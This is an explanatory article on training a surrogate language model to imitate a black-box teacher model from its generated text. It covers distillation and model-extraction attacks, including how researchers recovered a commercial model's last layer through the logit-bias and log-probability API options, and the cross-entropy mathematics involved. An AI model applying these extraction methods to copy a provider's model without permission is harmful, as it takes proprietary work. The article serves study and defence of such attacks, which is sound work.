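# Training a surrogate model to imitate a black-box language model from its generated text

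## The method and its setting

A developer trains a surrogate language model to reproduce the outputs of another model, the teacher. The teacher is typically a commercial product, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models, that runs on its provider's computers. Customers send it text (a prompt) and receive text (a response) through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The provider keeps the rest of the system private. To imitate the teacher, the developer collects many of its responses, treats each one as the correct answer to its prompt, and trains a smaller or cheaper model to give the same answers.

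Companies train surrogates of their own models to get versions that are cheaper to run. Security researchers train them to find flaws in services they cannot inspect. Some AI developers are accused of imitating rivals' products this way, which is why security researchers write of attacks and victims. In their papers, the "victim" or "target" is the teacher, the model being imitated. The surrogate is also called the "student" or "local model".

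### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is often a single token, and a rare word is often split into several. The full set of tokens is the model's vocabulary. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives the vocabulary size as 32,000 for Meta's LLaMA and roughly 100,000 for GPT-4.

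Given some text, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

These probabilities are the next-token distribution. For example, a toy model with only three tokens might give "cup" a logit of 2, "bowl" 1 and "jug" 0 after "She poured the milk into the". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

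The software that runs the model draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, until it draws a token that marks the end. A 500-token response comes from 500 such draws, each from a different distribution, and the reader sees only the tokens drawn, not the distributions.

Providers and users can change the probabilities used to draw each token through decoding settings. The best known is temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. In the milk example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "cup" from 0.67 to 0.87, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.51. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its APIs, gives a range of 0 to 2 with a default of 1.

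Suppose the draw lands on "bowl". The hard label at that position is only "bowl", even though the teacher gave "cup" a higher probability. The soft label is the whole distribution (0.67, 0.24 and 0.09). Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, explained why the difference matters with the example of an image classifier shown a photograph of a BMW. The classifier may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". That ratio carries information about how the classifier generalises, which the label "BMW" alone does not.

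Their experiments on handwritten digits bear this out. A small network trained the normal way made 146 errors on the test set, against 67 for a large one. When the small network also had to match the large one's soft labels, its errors fell to 74. They then removed every 3 from the examples used for the transfer. The small network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, once they had corrected its bias against a digit it had never met. (They tuned that correction on the test set, which flatters the figure.)

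### Levels of access

How closely a surrogate's developer can follow the teacher depends on how much of this machinery the provider exposes.

At the most open end, the provider publishes the model's weights, the numbers set by training, as Meta does with Llama. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the teacher, alter it, and read the soft label at every position of any text. Imitation is still useful here for making a small model from a large one. Hinton and colleagues had this kind of access because they had built the teachers themselves.

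An API could also keep the weights private and return the full set of logits for each prompt. Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that did so, but they analysed the case because it shows how much an attacker can learn from logits. The last step of a language model multiplies an internal vector of $h$ numbers by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, so every logit vector lies in a space of $h$ dimensions. In the LLaMA models $h$ is between 4,096 and 8,192, far smaller than the vocabulary. An attacker who collects more than $h$ logit vectors can find $h$ by counting how many are linearly independent. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with $h$ = 2,048, the count levelled off at 2,048. The same vectors yield the matrix itself, up to an unknown change of coordinates. Carlini and colleagues also describe a refinement, which *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) restates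 geometrically. The model's final normalisation step puts its internal vectors on a sphere, so the logits lie on an ellipsoid, and fitting that ellipsoid leaves only a rotation or reflection unknown.

Commercial APIs have offered narrower access. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a recipe for developers, describes an option that returns the log probability of each generated token and of up to five of the most likely tokens at that position, which amounts to a soft label with nearly all of its entries missing. Some APIs have also let users add a chosen number to a token's logit, a control called logit bias. Carlini and colleagues combined the two options to reconstruct full logits from OpenAI's older ada and babbage models, and recovered the entire last matrix of each for under $20 in total. They also found the internal width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI asked them not to publish. *Logits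 of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) uses the same architectural bottleneck to estimate that width at about 4,096.

Carlini and colleagues recovered the teacher's actual weights for one matrix, but this did not give them a working model. Imitation produces a working model without recovering any of the teacher's weights. They saw no obvious way to extend their method past a single layer. Unlike imitation, every version of it needed the logit bias control. Visible log probabilities made it about ten times cheaper, though a slower version worked without them. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers disclosed the problem.

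With text-only access, the developer has only prompts and responses. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, define this setting as one without access to the teacher's parameters, gradients, hidden states, token probabilities or private training data. The developer therefore gets only hard labels (the tokens the teacher generated) and has to estimate any soft labels (the teacher's token probabilities).

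Real services do not fit neatly into these levels. OpenAI's reference page still lists log probabilities and logit bias, with a warning that support varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, which produce intermediate text before they answer. The page counts "visible output tokens" and "reasoning tokens" separately. Reasoning models can fall short even of full text access, because providers often hide the intermediate text and the surrogate's developer sees only the final answer.

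### The procedure in outline

Liu and colleagues divide the process into four stages. Their benchmark is a convenient example because its teacher, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, has public weights but is treated as a text-only service in the experiments.

The developer first collects prompts. Liu and colleagues drew theirs from twelve public datasets, including real chat conversations, mathematics problems and science questions, and discarded any answers that came with them. The number of prompts sent to the teacher is the query budget, 1,000 by default in their comparisons. The teacher answers each prompt, and the developer stores the prompt with its answer.

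Training usually starts from a model that can already handle language, in this case Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has about a ninth as many parameters as the teacher. At each position in a stored response, the training program adjusts the surrogate's weights to raise the probability it gives to the teacher's token. The program minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. Researchers call this method sequence-level distillation, or SeqKD, when it is applied to whole responses.

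The last stage is evaluation on prompts not used in training. Liu and colleagues report capability (how well the surrogate solves the tasks) separately from fidelity (how closely its outputs match the teacher's). Capability can rise while fidelity falls, for example when the surrogate correctly solves a sum that the teacher gets wrong.

### Distillation, model extraction and training-data extraction

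Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually with the approval of the second model's owner. Model extraction, or model stealing, means using query access to copy a model that its owner wants to keep private. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes an adversary who can query a model without knowing its parameters or training data, and who tries to build an equivalent or near-equivalent one.

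The mathematics can be identical. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, write the extraction of a model's functionality as

$$M' = \arg\min_{M' \in \mathcal{H}} \sum_{(x,y)} \mathcal{L}(M'(x), y)$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the teacher's response, $\mathcal{L}$ a measure of how far the surrogate's output lies from that response, and $\mathcal{H}$ the set of models to choose from. A distillation paper could print the same line without changing a symbol. What separates the two practices is permission and purpose, though practical differences follow from that. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, point out that someone copying another party's model does not know what data the teacher trained on, so the prompts tend to come from outside its usual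 territory. Most APIs also withhold the probabilities that an owner would use for distillation.

Unlike surrogate training, training-data extraction aims to make the model reproduce passages it memorised during training, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and it doesn't require a surrogate. Zhao and colleagues classify it as model extraction, on the grounds that the data is the source of the model's behaviour. That grouping can be confusing, because the harm from training-data extraction falls mainly on the people in the data. The two subjects do overlap in one respect, since Tramèr and colleagues found that, for one type of classifier, a copied model revealed significant information about individual training examples.

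Imitation has uncontroversial uses. The original one is compression, which produces a small model that answers faster and runs on cheaper hardware. Another is building specialised models. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes task-specific distillation, which transfers one ability such as mathematics or coding, from attempts to copy a teacher's general competence, which typically take far more data. OpenAI sells a distillation product, and its reference page includes a setting that stores responses for distillation.

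Security testing is a third use. Wallace and colleagues trained imitations of commercial translation systems, searched for inputs that made the imitations produce errors, and tried the same inputs on the originals. When they changed 100°F to 102°F in an English cry for help, Google's system printed 22°C in the German translation. They wanted such faults found so that providers could patch them.

The contested use of this method is copying a competitor's model. Diao and colleagues describe companies that collect a rival's responses in bulk and train on them at a fraction of the original cost, and they cite Anthropic's report of large campaigns aimed at reasoning, tool use and coding. They object that this weakens the incentive to pay for fundamental research. A decade earlier, Tramèr and colleagues made the narrower commercial point that a provider that recovers its training costs through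 usage fees loses out if copying the model costs less than paying the fees.

### Where the method came from

Hinton and colleagues named distillation in 2015, and credited Rich Caruana and collaborators with showing earlier that a single small model could learn what a large group of models had learned. The 2015 method needed soft labels, the probabilities the teacher model assigns to each possible output, which the teacher's owners could obtain.

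In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues showed that a model could be copied by solving for its parameters, using the confidence values that many prediction services then returned with each answer. A logistic regression with $d$ inputs has $d+1$ unknown parameters, and each confidence value supplies one equation, so $d+1$ queries are enough to solve for the model. They trained a model in their own account on Amazon's service and, with 650 queries, produced a copy that agreed with the original on every input they tested. When a service returned only labels, extraction still worked for many kinds of model but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

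Kim and Rush (2016) took the step to text the same year in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, which aimed to produce smaller translation models. A teacher assigns every possible sentence a probability, the product of its token probabilities, but there are far too many sentences for a student to match them all. Kim and Rush instead trained the student with ordinary cross-entropy on a single translation of each source sentence. The student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss in quality. Because it trained only on finished sentences, the method carries over to text-only access. However, Kim and Rush owned the teacher and used its probabilities to search for a high-scoring translation.

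Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, brought extraction to modern language models. They copied classifiers and question-answering systems built on BERT, a pretrained model from Google, in some experiments with prompts made of random words. When the service hid its probabilities, the copies' accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on each of three tasks. Tramèr and colleagues faced a hundredfold penalty because they were solving for exact parameters, which uses every digit of a confidence value. Krishna and colleagues only needed a classifier that performed about as well as the original, and they started from a model that already handled English. Their tasks also had just two or three possible labels, so a label without probabilities left out much less information than it would with a vocabulary of 100,000.

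Wallace and colleagues removed that limitation in 2020. They sent about 4.5 million English sentences to the translation services of Google, Bing and Systran, received German text with no probabilities attached, and trained their own models on the results. On a standard news test, the imitations came within 0.6 points of the originals on BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. Of the early experiments, this one most resembles the imitation of today's chat models. But a request for advice or a short story has vastly more acceptable responses than a sentence has acceptable translations, so a single response leaves out far more of what the teacher could have produced.

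## Cross-entropy loss on the teacher's tokens

Once the developer has stored the teacher's responses, training the surrogate is ordinary supervised learning. The loss is the same one developers use to train language models on web text, and only the source of the target tokens differs. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for machine translation, classifies the method as data augmentation because the teacher only supplies extra training examples.

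### From a probability to a loss

Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_N$ the tokens of the teacher's response and $\theta$ the surrogate's weights. The probability that the surrogate gives to the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

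Training should make this product as large as possible, but the product is an awkward number to work with. If the surrogate gave each of 500 tokens a probability of one half, the product would be about $3 \times 10^{-151}$, far below the smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The logarithm also rises whenever its argument rises, so the weights that maximise one maximise the other. A change of sign then gives a quantity to minimise:

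$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

In *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024) write the loss this way, summed over all the stored responses, and treat it as the standard approach that their method should beat.

In information theory, the cross-entropy between a target distribution $q$ and the surrogate's distribution $p$ is $-\sum_v q_v \log p_v$, with one term for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. If the developer has the teacher's soft label, every term contributes. With text-only access, the target is "one-hot", meaning 1 for the token the teacher produced and 0 for all the others, so the sum reduces to minus the logarithm of the surrogate's probability for that token.

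### One position, worked through

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, and the surrogate gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at some position. If the teacher produced A, the loss is $-\ln 0.5 = 0.693$. If the teacher produced C, the loss is $-\ln 0.2 = 1.609$. If the teacher produced A and the surrogate had given it a probability of 0.99, the loss would be $-\ln 0.99 = 0.010$.

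To find out how the surrogate should change, write the loss in terms of the logits $z$, using the softmax formula:

$$L = -z_A + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating with respect to each logit gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j - t_j$$

where $t_j$ is 1 for the teacher's token and 0 otherwise. The gradient is therefore the surrogate's probabilities minus the one-hot target, which here is (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The negative entry means that raising A's logit lowers the loss. The entries always add up to zero, so A's gain comes out of B and C, in proportion to how probable the surrogate thought they were.

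An update subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a step size, from the logits. With a step size of 1, A's logit rises by 0.5, B's falls by 0.3 and C's falls by 0.2. The new probabilities are 0.681, 0.184 and 0.135, and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.384. Real training updates the network's weights instead of changing the logits directly. The program passes the gradient back through the network, averages it over thousands of positions, and takes much smaller steps.

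The same arithmetic shows how a hard label distorts the gradient. Suppose the teacher's real probabilities at this position were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With the soft label, the gradient would be the difference between the two distributions, (−0.1, 0, 0.1), which pushes A up slightly and C down slightly, with no push on B because the surrogate already had it right. The hard label pushes A up five times as hard and also pushes B down. These errors average out over many samples, but a developer seldom has more than one response to a given prompt.

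### A short response and teacher forcing

Suppose the prompt is "What do bees make?" and the teacher answers "Bees make honey." The response has five tokens, counting the full stop and the end-of-text marker. The surrogate's probabilities below are invented.

| Input after the prompt | Target token | Surrogate's probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Bees | 0.4 | 0.916 |
| Bees | make | 0.8 | 0.223 |
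| Bees make | honey | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| Bees make honey | . | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Bees make honey. | end of text | 0.6 | 0.511 |

The five probabilities multiply to 0.0864, and the five losses add up to 2.449, which is $-\ln 0.0864$. The average is 0.490 per token.

Most of that loss comes from phrasing rather than facts about bees. The surrogate gave "honey" nearly all of the probability, and the largest penalty falls on the first word, where it may have given "Honey" or "They" a higher probability. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on training small models to operate websites, identifies this as a drawback of text-only distillation. The teacher's text mixes its decisions (which button to click, what to answer) with its style and phrasing, and the small model has to learn both at once because the loss weights them equally.

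In the second row the input contains "Bees", even if the surrogate would have written "Honey" on its own. Feeding in the correct earlier tokens instead of the model's own is called teacher forcing. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a paper on image captioning, traces teacher forcing to work by Williams and Zipser in 1989, long before distillation. The "teacher" in the term is therefore the correct sequence, which in this case also comes from the teacher model.

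The developer has little choice but to use teacher forcing, because the hard label "make" is the teacher's continuation of "Bees" and would be nonsense after "Honey". To train the surrogate on its own opening, the developer would have to query the teacher at every position for a valid label. Teacher forcing is also fast, because the program knows the whole response in advance and can compute all five predictions in one pass. However, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SODA* that the finished surrogate has to continue from its own tokens instead of the teacher's, so errors can build up in long outputs.

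### Which tokens count

The surrogate receives the prompt as context, but the prompt's tokens normally add nothing to the loss because the training program sets their terms to zero. This is called masking. Liu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both mask the prompt. Masking makes sense in imitation because the teacher didn't write the prompts. A loss term for "What do bees make?" would train the surrogate to generate questions and would carry no information about the teacher.

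Masking the prompt tokens may still not give the best model. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) trained five starting models on three datasets with 35 combinations of prompt-token and response-token weights, producing 525 models. On scores averaged over five benchmarks, the usual setting of 0 for prompts and 1 for responses did not come first for any of the fifteen pairings of model and dataset. The best setting beat it by 6.55% on average.

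This evidence is weaker than it sounds. If all 35 settings were equally good and the winner were random, the usual one would still have about a 65% chance of never coming first in the fifteen pairings. Picking the best of 35 by its benchmark score also inflates the gain, and more than half of the gains were under 3%. But six were above 10%, which is harder to attribute to luck. The largest, 20%, was for Mistral-7B trained on 52,000 responses from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, the kind of data a surrogate learns from.

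The benefit of prompt loss seems to depend on response length. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found that a small loss weight on the prompt (0.01 to 0.5) helped on multiple-choice and short-answer benchmarks when the training responses were short. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) reports that masking the prompt slightly lowered the score, from 39.4 to 38.7, after training on 30,000 synthetic examples. A plausible reason is that training on prompts in a language the model barely knows helps it learn that language. All of these studies scored models on benchmarks, not on resemblance to a teacher, so they don't show whether prompt loss would help or hurt fidelity.

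The end-of-response token belongs in the loss, because it trains the surrogate when to stop. A text-only service returns the teacher's words without this token, so the developer has to add one, as Liu and colleagues did. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, accidentally left the token out of the loss while continuing to pretrain a model. Its score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, fell by 47% to 25.14. The model was often giving the right answer and then continuing to write, though the drop looked like a loss of reasoning ability. Restoring the token to the loss, with the same data, raised the score to 66.44, higher than before the extra training.

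Padding can cause the same bug. Training code pads short responses with a filler token so that all sequences in a batch have the same length, then masks the filler in the loss. If the end token is also the filler, the mask covers the real end token too, so *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) recommends a separate padding token.

Responses that hit a length limit need different treatment because the teacher never ended them. *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025), which concerns models trained on their own outputs, describes a sensible rule of counting the end tokens that the model sampled and adding none where the limit cut the text off.

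### Averaging by token or by response

Training programs process many responses together, and a plain sum would grow with the amount of text, so they usually divide it by something. There are two common choices. For a batch of $R$ responses, where response $r$ has $N_r$ tokens and $\ell_{r,i}$ is the loss at its $i$-th token, they are

$$L_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_r \sum_i \ell_{r,i}}{\sum_r N_r} \qquad\qquad L_{\text{response}} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_r \frac{1}{N_r}\sum_i \ell_{r,i}$$

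If a batch contains a 10-token reply with an average loss of 2.0 per token and a 490-token reply with an average of 0.5, the loss is 0.53 averaged over tokens and 1.25 averaged over responses. The short reply has 2% of the weight in the token average and half in the response average, where each of its tokens counts 49 times as much as a token of the long reply. A surrogate trained with the token average therefore learns mostly from the teacher's long answers.

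Both choices are valid, and some developers use both. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on an NVIDIA model, describes training in two stages, first with the token average and then with the response average so that long outputs dominate less.

It's also easy to compute the response average by mistake when you want the token average. A large batch often doesn't fit in memory, so the program splits it into mini-batches and combines their gradients. If it averages within each mini-batch and then averages the results, a mini-batch of short responses counts as much as one of long responses. With one response per mini-batch, which is common for large models, this gives exactly the response average.

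Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found this bug in several widely used training frameworks. They were training models on reasoning text generated by DeepSeek-R1. Fixing the averaging alone raised the mean benchmark score from 48.3 to 49.1, a small gain of about one standard deviation across three runs. A second bug, which silently discarded most of the gradient, lowered scores much more, and fixing it alone raised the mean to 53.4. Many papers had compared new methods against a baseline of plain cross-entropy on a teacher's text that was weakened in this way.

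*Tulu 3* (2024), an account of training open models at the Allen Institute for AI, describes the same averaging problem and a simple fix, which is to sum the loss instead of averaging it. The sum doesn't depend on how the program splits the batch.

*A Model Can Help Itself* shows mathematically that even a correct token average shifts the expected training target in small batches. The average divides the summed loss by the total length of the responses in the batch, so a long response increases the divisor of its own loss and counts for a little less than it would in a plain sum.

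### When the tokenizers differ

The teacher and the surrogate often split text into different tokens. The service returns a string of characters, and the surrogate's tokenizer divides it again. Suppose the teacher generated "honeybee" as one token and the surrogate's vocabulary has only "honey" and "bee". The loss then has two terms for the teacher's one draw. If the surrogate gives "honey" a probability of 0.2 and then "bee" 0.9, the whole word gets 0.18, and the two losses (1.609 and 0.105) add up to $-\ln 0.18$, or about 1.715. The product rule holds for any way of splitting the text, so the method still works. The index $i$ in the loss counts the surrogate's tokens.

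Training on text has the advantage of working even when the surrogate and teacher use different tokenizers. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* explains that matching next-token distributions position by position requires both a shared tokenizer and the teacher's full distribution. For example, a soft label for "honeybee" is of little direct use to a surrogate that has no such token.

Published experiments differ in whether the surrogate shares the teacher's tokenizer. Liu and colleagues paired a Llama teacher with a Llama surrogate and a Qwen teacher with a Qwen surrogate, so each pair shares one. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on text from GPT-5-Chat, which is closer to the commercial case. Per-token losses from surrogates with different tokenizers are not comparable, because a tokenizer that cuts text into smaller pieces spreads the same total loss over more tokens.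 Loss per response or per character avoids this problem.

### A published example: learning to rewrite text

*Reformulation is All You Need* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used this loss to copy one narrow skill from GPT-4o, rewriting text to protect classifiers from attack. An attacker can often flip a classifier's label, for example from positive to negative on a film review, by changing a few characters or swapping in synonyms that a human reader would hardly notice. Rewriting the input before classification tends to remove the attack while keeping the meaning. GPT-4o rewrote each input in three ways (a paraphrase, a summary, and a translation into another language and back), and the final label came from a vote among the classifier's three predictions.

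Sending every input to a cloud service costs money and exposes private text, so they also trained local replacements. They collected 10,000 sentences from the internet, had GPT-4o rewrite each in the three ways, and trained three surrogates from GPT-2, a small open model from 2019. GPT-4o supplied only text, so they trained on hard labels alone:

$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\log P_s(w_1 \mid x) - \log P_s(w_2 \mid x, w_1) - \dots - \log P_s(w_N \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{N-1})$$

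Here $x$ is the original sentence, $w_1, \dots, w_N$ are the tokens of GPT-4o's rewrite, and $P_s$ is the surrogate's probability. The formula is the loss derived above, written out term by term. For teachers with public weights, the loss has a second term, the KL divergence between the teacher's and the surrogate's distributions.

The table gives the accuracy (in percent) of a BERT classifier on film reviews, with no defence, with GPT-4o's rewrites, and with the surrogates' rewrites. (A caption in the paper attributes the same figures to a different classifier on news articles, but the discussion and the appendix agree on BERT and film reviews.)

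| Attack | No defence | GPT-4o rewrites | GPT-2 surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.70 | 92.06 | 88.81 |
| DeepWordBug (character changes) | 15.52 | 89.53 | 85.92 |
| PWWS (synonyms) | 12.27 | 81.95 | 76.53 |
| TextBugger (characters and words) | 27.44 | 88.81 | 80.14 |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 4.69 | 79.06 | 74.01 |

The surrogates are 3 to 9 points behind GPT-4o but far ahead of using no defence. They also lower accuracy on unaltered reviews by about 3 points. Jiang and colleagues ran a second set of tests on classifiers with a hidden trigger planted during training. When the trigger was a rare word, rewriting with either system cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 12%. When the trigger was a poetic style, the rate fell from 78.7% to 23.5% with GPT-4o but only to 35.4% with the surrogates.

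So hard labels from a commercial model can transfer a useful skill to a very weak one. But part of the result depends on the vote, since the individual surrogates did worse than GPT-4o on most tasks. The result is also measured by the classifier's accuracy, which is a poor measure of fidelity because a rewrite could share almost no phrases with GPT-4o's version and still remove the trick.

### Training choices and overfitting

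The formula leaves many choices open, and recent papers make different ones. The table includes one recipe unrelated to imitation, as an example of an ordinary setup. It comes from *Rounding in Preconditioner Space* (2026), a paper on saving memory during training.

| Study | Starting model | Training examples | Epochs | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (main comparison) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,000 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
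| Chen and colleagues (cross-entropy stage) | Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models | about 192,000 | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Chatterjee and colleagues | Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral models | 1,000, 52,000 or 150,000 | 5, 2 or 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ (Mistral 5 × 10⁻⁶) |
| *Rounding in Preconditioner Space* | Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B | 50,000 | 1 | 10⁻⁵ |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The learning rate is the step size for the weights.

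Most of the imitation runs start from an instruction-tuned model, which already answers questions in chat form. This saves training, but much of the surrogate's score then comes from what the model could already do, so the score is meaningful only when compared with the model's score before imitation training. Liu and colleagues switched to a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, when they tested defences.

They also trained low-rank adapters (LoRA) and kept the original weights fixed. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix and trains only those two. At their rank of 16, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. This takes far fewer computing resources and limits how much the surrogate can change.

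These settings can affect results more than the differences that papers set out to measure. Limozin and colleagues repeated another group's supervised training with that group's settings, which had a tenth of Limozin's learning rate and twice the batch size. The average score was 48.3, compared with 53.8 under Limozin's settings. Liu and colleagues compare SeqKD with two other methods that use the same loss but collect or process the responses differently. Those two ran for two epochs at ten times SeqKD's learning rate, which may explain some of the gap between the methods.

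Too much training can make the surrogate memorise the teacher's responses. With hard labels, the loss at each position reaches zero only when the surrogate gives the teacher's token a probability of 1. The gradient therefore keeps pushing towards 1, even where the teacher spread its probability over several tokens. A large enough surrogate can bring the training loss close to zero by memorising the stored responses. A perfect copy of a teacher that samples its text would not reach zero loss, because some of the teacher's choices are random.

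Developers usually check for overfitting by holding back some of the teacher's responses and computing the same loss on them during training. If the training loss keeps falling while the held-out loss starts to rise, the surrogate is fitting quirks of particular responses, and a careful developer stops there or goes back to an earlier checkpoint. *Rounding in Preconditioner Space* describes such a split, with 2% of the data held out and the learning rate chosen by held-out loss. Liu and colleagues instead kept the final checkpoint of every run, which avoids tuning on their test results but would not show whether a run had gone on too long.

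Liang and colleagues call the memorising of specific responses "preference overfitting", and argue that this loss is especially prone to it when there are few queries. With a vocabulary of 100,000 there are $10^{2500}$ possible responses of 500 tokens, and each query reveals one. A surrogate already trained on English can generalise without seeing every response, so the argument is weaker than it seems. But it does explain why training on a handful of responses can make the surrogate assign high probability to some exact wordings without imitating the teacher any better elsewhere.

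Held-out loss can also mislead, because the held-out prompts usually come from the same pool as the training prompts. The loss can be low even when the surrogate improves little on other kinds of prompts. Chen and colleagues' scores for Llama-3.1-8B trained with cross-entropy fit this pattern. GPT-4o graded the answers on a scale where 50 means they are as good as its own. The score rose by 2.8 points on unseen prompts from the same chat collection as the training data, and by 0.3 to 1.1 points on three other sets of prompts.

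## What sampled text reveals about the teacher's probabilities

A hard label is a single token that the teacher samples from a list of up to 100,000 probabilities. One sample reveals little about those probabilities, but a great many reveal almost everything, and minimizing the cross-entropy loss over the samples moves the surrogate's probabilities toward the teacher's.

### One token as an estimate of the soft label

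Take the same surrogate as before, which gives the tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and suppose this time that the teacher's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The developer cannot see those last three numbers. The teacher draws one token, and the surrogate's loss is 0.693 if the token is A, 1.204 if it is B and 1.609 if it is C. Over many draws the average is

$$0.7 \times 0.693 + 0.2 \times 1.204 + 0.1 \times 1.609 = 0.887$$

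A developer with the soft label would compute exactly this number, because the soft-label loss weights the same three logarithms by the same three probabilities. In *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026) point out that, for language models in general, the loss on a token sampled from the teacher is an unbiased estimate of the loss on the teacher's whole distribution, meaning that its average equals that loss.

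The average loss has two parts. With $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p$ for the surrogate's,

$$-\sum_v q_v \log p_v = -\sum_v q_v \log q_v + \sum_v q_v \log \frac{q_v}{p_v}$$

The first term on the right is the teacher's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability and is zero when one token is certain. The second is the KL divergence from the teacher to the surrogate. In the example, they are 0.802 and 0.085. Training the surrogate cannot change the teacher's entropy, so it can lower the average loss only by lowering the KL divergence, which is lowest when the two distributions are equal.

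The gradient works the same way. It is the surrogate's probabilities minus the one-hot target, so it depends on the draw:

| Teacher's token | How often | Gradient for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |
| B | 20% | (0.5, −0.7, 0.2) |
| C | 10% | (0.5, 0.3, −0.8) |
| Weighted average | | (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1) |

The soft label gives (0.5 − 0.7, 0.3 − 0.2, 0.2 − 0.1), which is the same (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1). With unlimited text, a surrogate flexible enough to represent any distribution would therefore learn the teacher's probabilities without access to them. The same is true of whole responses, because their loss is a sum over positions.

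The loss on sampled text is the sum of the teacher's entropy and the surrogate's divergence from the teacher, and the text alone doesn't show how much each contributes. A developer who measures a loss of 0.887 on held-out responses cannot tell whether the teacher's entropy is 0.802 and the surrogate's divergence is 0.085, or whether the entropy is 0.887 and the surrogate already matches the teacher perfectly.

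### How many draws it takes

An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. In the example, 30% of draws produce a gradient that lowers the surrogate's probability for A, even though the teacher's is higher. The gradient's entry for A has a standard deviation of 0.46 across draws, more than twice its average size of 0.2. Averaging over $n$ draws from the same context divides that noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so reducing it to a tenth of the average size takes about 525 draws.

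It takes far more draws to estimate the probability of an unlikely token. If the teacher gives a token probability $q$, the share of $n$ draws that land on it has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{(1-q)/(qn)}$. The table gives the number of draws needed to bring this error down to 10%.

| Teacher's probability for the token | Draws for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 43 |
| 0.1 | 900 |
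| 0.01 | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 99,900 |

Landing within 10% of the true value with 95% confidence takes about four times as many samples. A token with probability 0.01 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a hundred draws. A developer who only wants good answers can ignore tokens that rare, but they matter to a security researcher looking for a service's uncommon failures.

These draws must all come from the same context, meaning the same prompt and the same earlier tokens, and a context almost never recurs beyond the start of a response. Sending one prompt 9,900 times gives 9,900 draws of the first token, but the responses then diverge. If every position had the example's probabilities, two responses that matched so far would also match on the next token with probability 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, and about one pair in 470 would match for ten tokens. Real text has many predictable positions,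 so responses match for longer, but few match for a whole sentence.

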